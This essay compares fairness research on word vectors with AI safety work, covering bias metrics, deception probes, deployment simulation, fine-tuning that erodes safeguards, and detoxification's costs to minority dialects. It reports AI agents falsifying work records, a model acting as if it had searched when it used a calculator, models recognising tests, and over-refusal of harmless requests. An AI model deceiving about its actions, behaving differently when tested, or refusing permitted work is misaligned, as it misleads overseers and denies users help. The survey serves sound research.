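When language software still ran on word vectors, fairness researchers were already asking whether stereotyped associations predict unfair decisions. They also studied whether debiasing lasts through later training, what "unbiased" should mean, and who a fix makes worse off. All four questions also apply to AI safety, but alignment researchers have studied some much more than others.

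### Test scores and behaviour in use

Researchers who debiased word vectors assumed that a lower bias score for the vectors means less bias in the software that uses them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed this. They tested the assumption for WEAT, the association test that Gonen and Goldberg also used. They trained English and Spanish vectors with word2vec and with fastText, a similar program that also learns vectors for fragments of words. To get a wide range of scores, they reduced the bias in some vectors and increased it in others. They left out hard debiasing and GN-GloVe because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these methods leave a word's neighbours in place.

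They then used the vectors in hundreds of systems for coreference and hate speech detection, and measured the performance gap between groups in each system. The gaps did not correlate consistently with WEAT scores across tasks and languages. For English coreference, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec and absent with fastText. For Spanish hate speech detection, it was sometimes negative. They advised testing the application itself for bias.

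Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. The standard WEAT lists cover subjects such as mathematics and art, while the coreference test is about occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) therefore computed WEAT with words from each application's own data. The table gives the range of correlations it found using 45 sets of vectors.

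| Words used for WEAT | Correlation with coreference bias | Correlation with hate-speech bias |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the application's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

A score computed from word vectors can predict bias very well in some applications but not in others. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends directly on associations between words, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Even in coreference, vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1. Finding out which applications a score works for requires measuring bias in the applications themselves.

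The problem also affects chat models. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. Choosing the least biased of seven models by the standard tests was no better than chance at finding the least biased model on the realistic tasks. Results on the realistic tasks didn't agree much with one another either, so a single realistic test would not solve the problem.

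The matching question in AI safety is whether a good score on a probe or benchmark predicts what a model does once people use it. *AgentDecept* (2026) used linear probes to look for falsification in records of AI agents' work. The probe scored 0.979 on the usual measure, the chance that a random case of falsification ranks above a random neutral case. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. At the looser threshold, a company that monitors a million neutral turns a day would get 20,000 false alarms a day.

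Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes also pick up accidental cues and flag honest answers. Their best general-purpose probe improved the same 0-to-1 measure by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so the larger figure shows what might be possible for someone who knows in advance which type of deception to expect.

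The most direct test of prediction comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in real conversations after release. The usual alternative is to test the model on prompts that have provoked bad behaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

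The simulation's predicted rates correlated at 0.91 with the real ones, on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates would not change did about as well overall, and the simulation beat that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories. The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real one was 35.2.

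Ordinary safety tests predict poorly partly because a chat model can often recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise with word vectors. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Simulated conversations looked much more like real ones. But the simulation method works best with recent private conversations, which outsiders don't have. With an older public collection, it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

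Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a more general reason for the gap. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting, including its users. Suppose two hospitals use the same model. One passes on its first answer about a drug interaction, and the other makes it ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. No test of M alone can tell these systems apart. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found the same kind of gap between vectors and the systems that use them.

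Alignment researchers have therefore not ignored this finding, but OpenAI's comparison appeared more than five years after the one for word vectors. Some of the delay is understandable, since nobody could compare predictions with real use until many people were using chat models.

### Fixes made before fine-tuning

Many developers take a pretrained model and fine-tune it for their own task. If it were enough to debias the shared model once, all of them would benefit. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They fine-tuned it to name people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they edited its word vectors:

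h′ = h − γ[(h·v₁)v₁ + (h·v₂)v₂ + …]

This is the projection from hard debiasing, with several directions v and an adjustable strength γ. The edit reduced RoBERTa's own preference for "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations, but the fine-tuned classifier was about as unfair as before. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. A version that had never been pretrained had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (correlation 0.93).

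The fine-tuning data explained much more of the result than RoBERTa's bias did. A 10% rise in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate of correct answers for women relative to men. Reducing RoBERTa's bias by as much as the edit had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. These are correlations, and balancing the numbers of women and men in the fine-tuning data didn't help. In the toxicity task, removing every comment that mentioned a group made the classifier fairer only if the model had not been pretrained. Pretrained RoBERTa had apparently already learned that words such as "gay" often appear in insults.

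Other debiasing methods may have longer-lasting effects. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested adding a round of training that penalises bias, before the final fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that this step can reduce bias in later tasks. They think their own results are compatible with it because both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

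Alignment researchers were quick to study the matching problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work from 2023 onwards as showing that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), versions of Llama 2 and Mistral complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film reviews or computer code. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones, and tests remedies designed for that problem.

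The two problems have different causes. In the biographies, the stereotype was present in the fine-tuning data, so the classifier could learn it again. School mathematics contains no harmful instructions, so a model that becomes more harmful after fine-tuning on it must be using something it learned earlier. This fits the evidence that safety training leaves old abilities in place. Steed and colleagues' result alone would have suggested that clean fine-tuning data is fairly safe.

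The size of the effect is also in dispute. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, and that some supposedly harmless datasets contain examples that moderation software flags. By contrast, ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues had added after pretraining. Some of the improvements in Claude's behaviour, however, lasted through further training. So how well a safeguard holds up seems to depend on how developers built it as well as on the later training data.

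### The meaning of "unbiased", "safe" and "forgotten"

A debiasing method needs some idea of what an unbiased system would be like. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) compared the stated motives of 146 papers on bias in language software with what each paper measured or tried to fix. It found that 16% of the papers gave vague motives or none, and 32% gave no ethical reason, often citing only concerns about system performance. Thirty papers mentioned unfair distribution of things such as jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

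Many papers instead measured stereotypes and imagined their effect on something like résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues quote Bolukbasi's team as an example of this in work on word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg likewise imagine a résumé classifier. Blodgett and colleagues argue that demeaning a group is harmful in itself, even if it never keeps someone from getting a job, and that researchers should say which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why.

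The philosophers Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, likewise question whether anyone can define an "unbiased" state without making value judgements. They separate three tasks: finding out which associations a model has, deciding which would be better, and changing them. A probe or a projection can help find and change associations, but someone still has to decide which ones to change. Copying society as it is also involves a decision. In one set of images, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on them raised the difference to 68%. Someone would still have to decide whether a model should keep the original 33% difference.

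"Safe" and "forgotten" raise the same difficulty when knowledge has both good and bad uses. Details of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine developer or someone planning an attack. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is exact, but it applies to whichever facts someone chooses to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining data filter in effect became their working definition of dangerous biology. A score for forgetting can't show whether that definition was right, because losing any targeted fact raises the score.

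Alignment researchers have still been more explicit than many of the researchers whose work the 2020 survey covered. O'Brien and colleagues name the harm (help with building a weapon), the person they want to stop (someone who can retrain the model) and the amount of retraining they tested. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also gives reasons, but that meets only part of Blodgett and colleagues' demand, since they also want researchers to work with the communities a system affects.

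Similar doubts now apply to safety benchmarks. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders check 16 alignment benchmarks for eight features that matter when people work with a model. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions or how uncertain it is. A system can score well for giving true answers even if its users can't tell them from its false ones. The audit covered selected well-known benchmarks, several of which test general helpfulness, so it doesn't show that tests of dangerous knowledge have the same fault. The team also chose the features they consider important, which is a value judgement too, though they state it openly.

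In a further test with three models and 180 transcripts, the team added an instruction telling the models to help users check the answers. One model then got the top score for this, while another didn't change. A developer can't assume that an instruction that fixes the problem in one model will fix it in another.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) makes a simpler objection. Many benchmarks test whether a model knows ethical principles, but a model can correctly answer that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has bad consequences. The paper's own benchmark puts models in situations where behaving well means, for example, accepting embarrassment or abandoning a goal. As with the gap between explicit and implicit bias, a model's stated opinion here is a poor guide to its decisions.

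### Who bears the cost

Detoxification, an early kind of safety training, makes a language model less likely to produce abusive text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four methods on GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues later used to study preference training. One method fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and the others used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select its output. All four made the output less toxic.

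To find out what else had changed, they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. One of the steering methods raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in what they call White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

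GPT-2 also got worse at African American English. The original model already had about three times the perplexity on tweets in this dialect as on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of another method, the ratio rose to almost 400. The model would be of little use to anyone at that extreme setting, but the gap widened with strength for every method they measured this way.

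Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. Every detoxified model was more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English. The crowd workers may have judged this dialect less reliably, but comparing two continuations of the same tweet limits the problem.

The cause was the training labels. People unfamiliar with African American English often mark it as toxic, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A method that learns from such labels pushes the model away from the dialect and from mentions of minorities, as well as from abuse. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

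In today's chat models, the most obvious side effect of this kind is over-refusal, when a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Safety researchers have measured it for several years. XSTest, a benchmark released by Paul Röttger and others in 2023, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Sun and colleagues saw a similar side effect. After they trained all the layers of a Llama model to notice race, it failed to answer far more of the questions on a bias benchmark.

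Overall rates like these don't show who gets refused. Suppose that 900 people send a chatbot harmless requests in standard English and 100 send harmless requests in another dialect, and that it refuses 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. The overall rate of 3.8% looks acceptable, but the second group is refused ten times as often. Hofmann and colleagues found covert stereotypes about African American English, which is a good reason to compare refusal rates across dialects.

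Unlearning also harms some people more than others. A small average loss of other knowledge can hide a large loss in one subject, and the strongest edits that Suslik and colleagues tried clearly damaged knowledge of subjects related to the unwanted ones. If the unwanted subject is dangerous biology, biologists and their students are the most likely to notice. Circuit breaking could affect them even when they supply the facts themselves.

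Xu and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt to these cases. Researchers could send a chat model the same harmless requests in two dialects, or ask an unlearned model about several subjects close to the one it unlearned, and report the results for each dialect or subject separately instead of averaging them.
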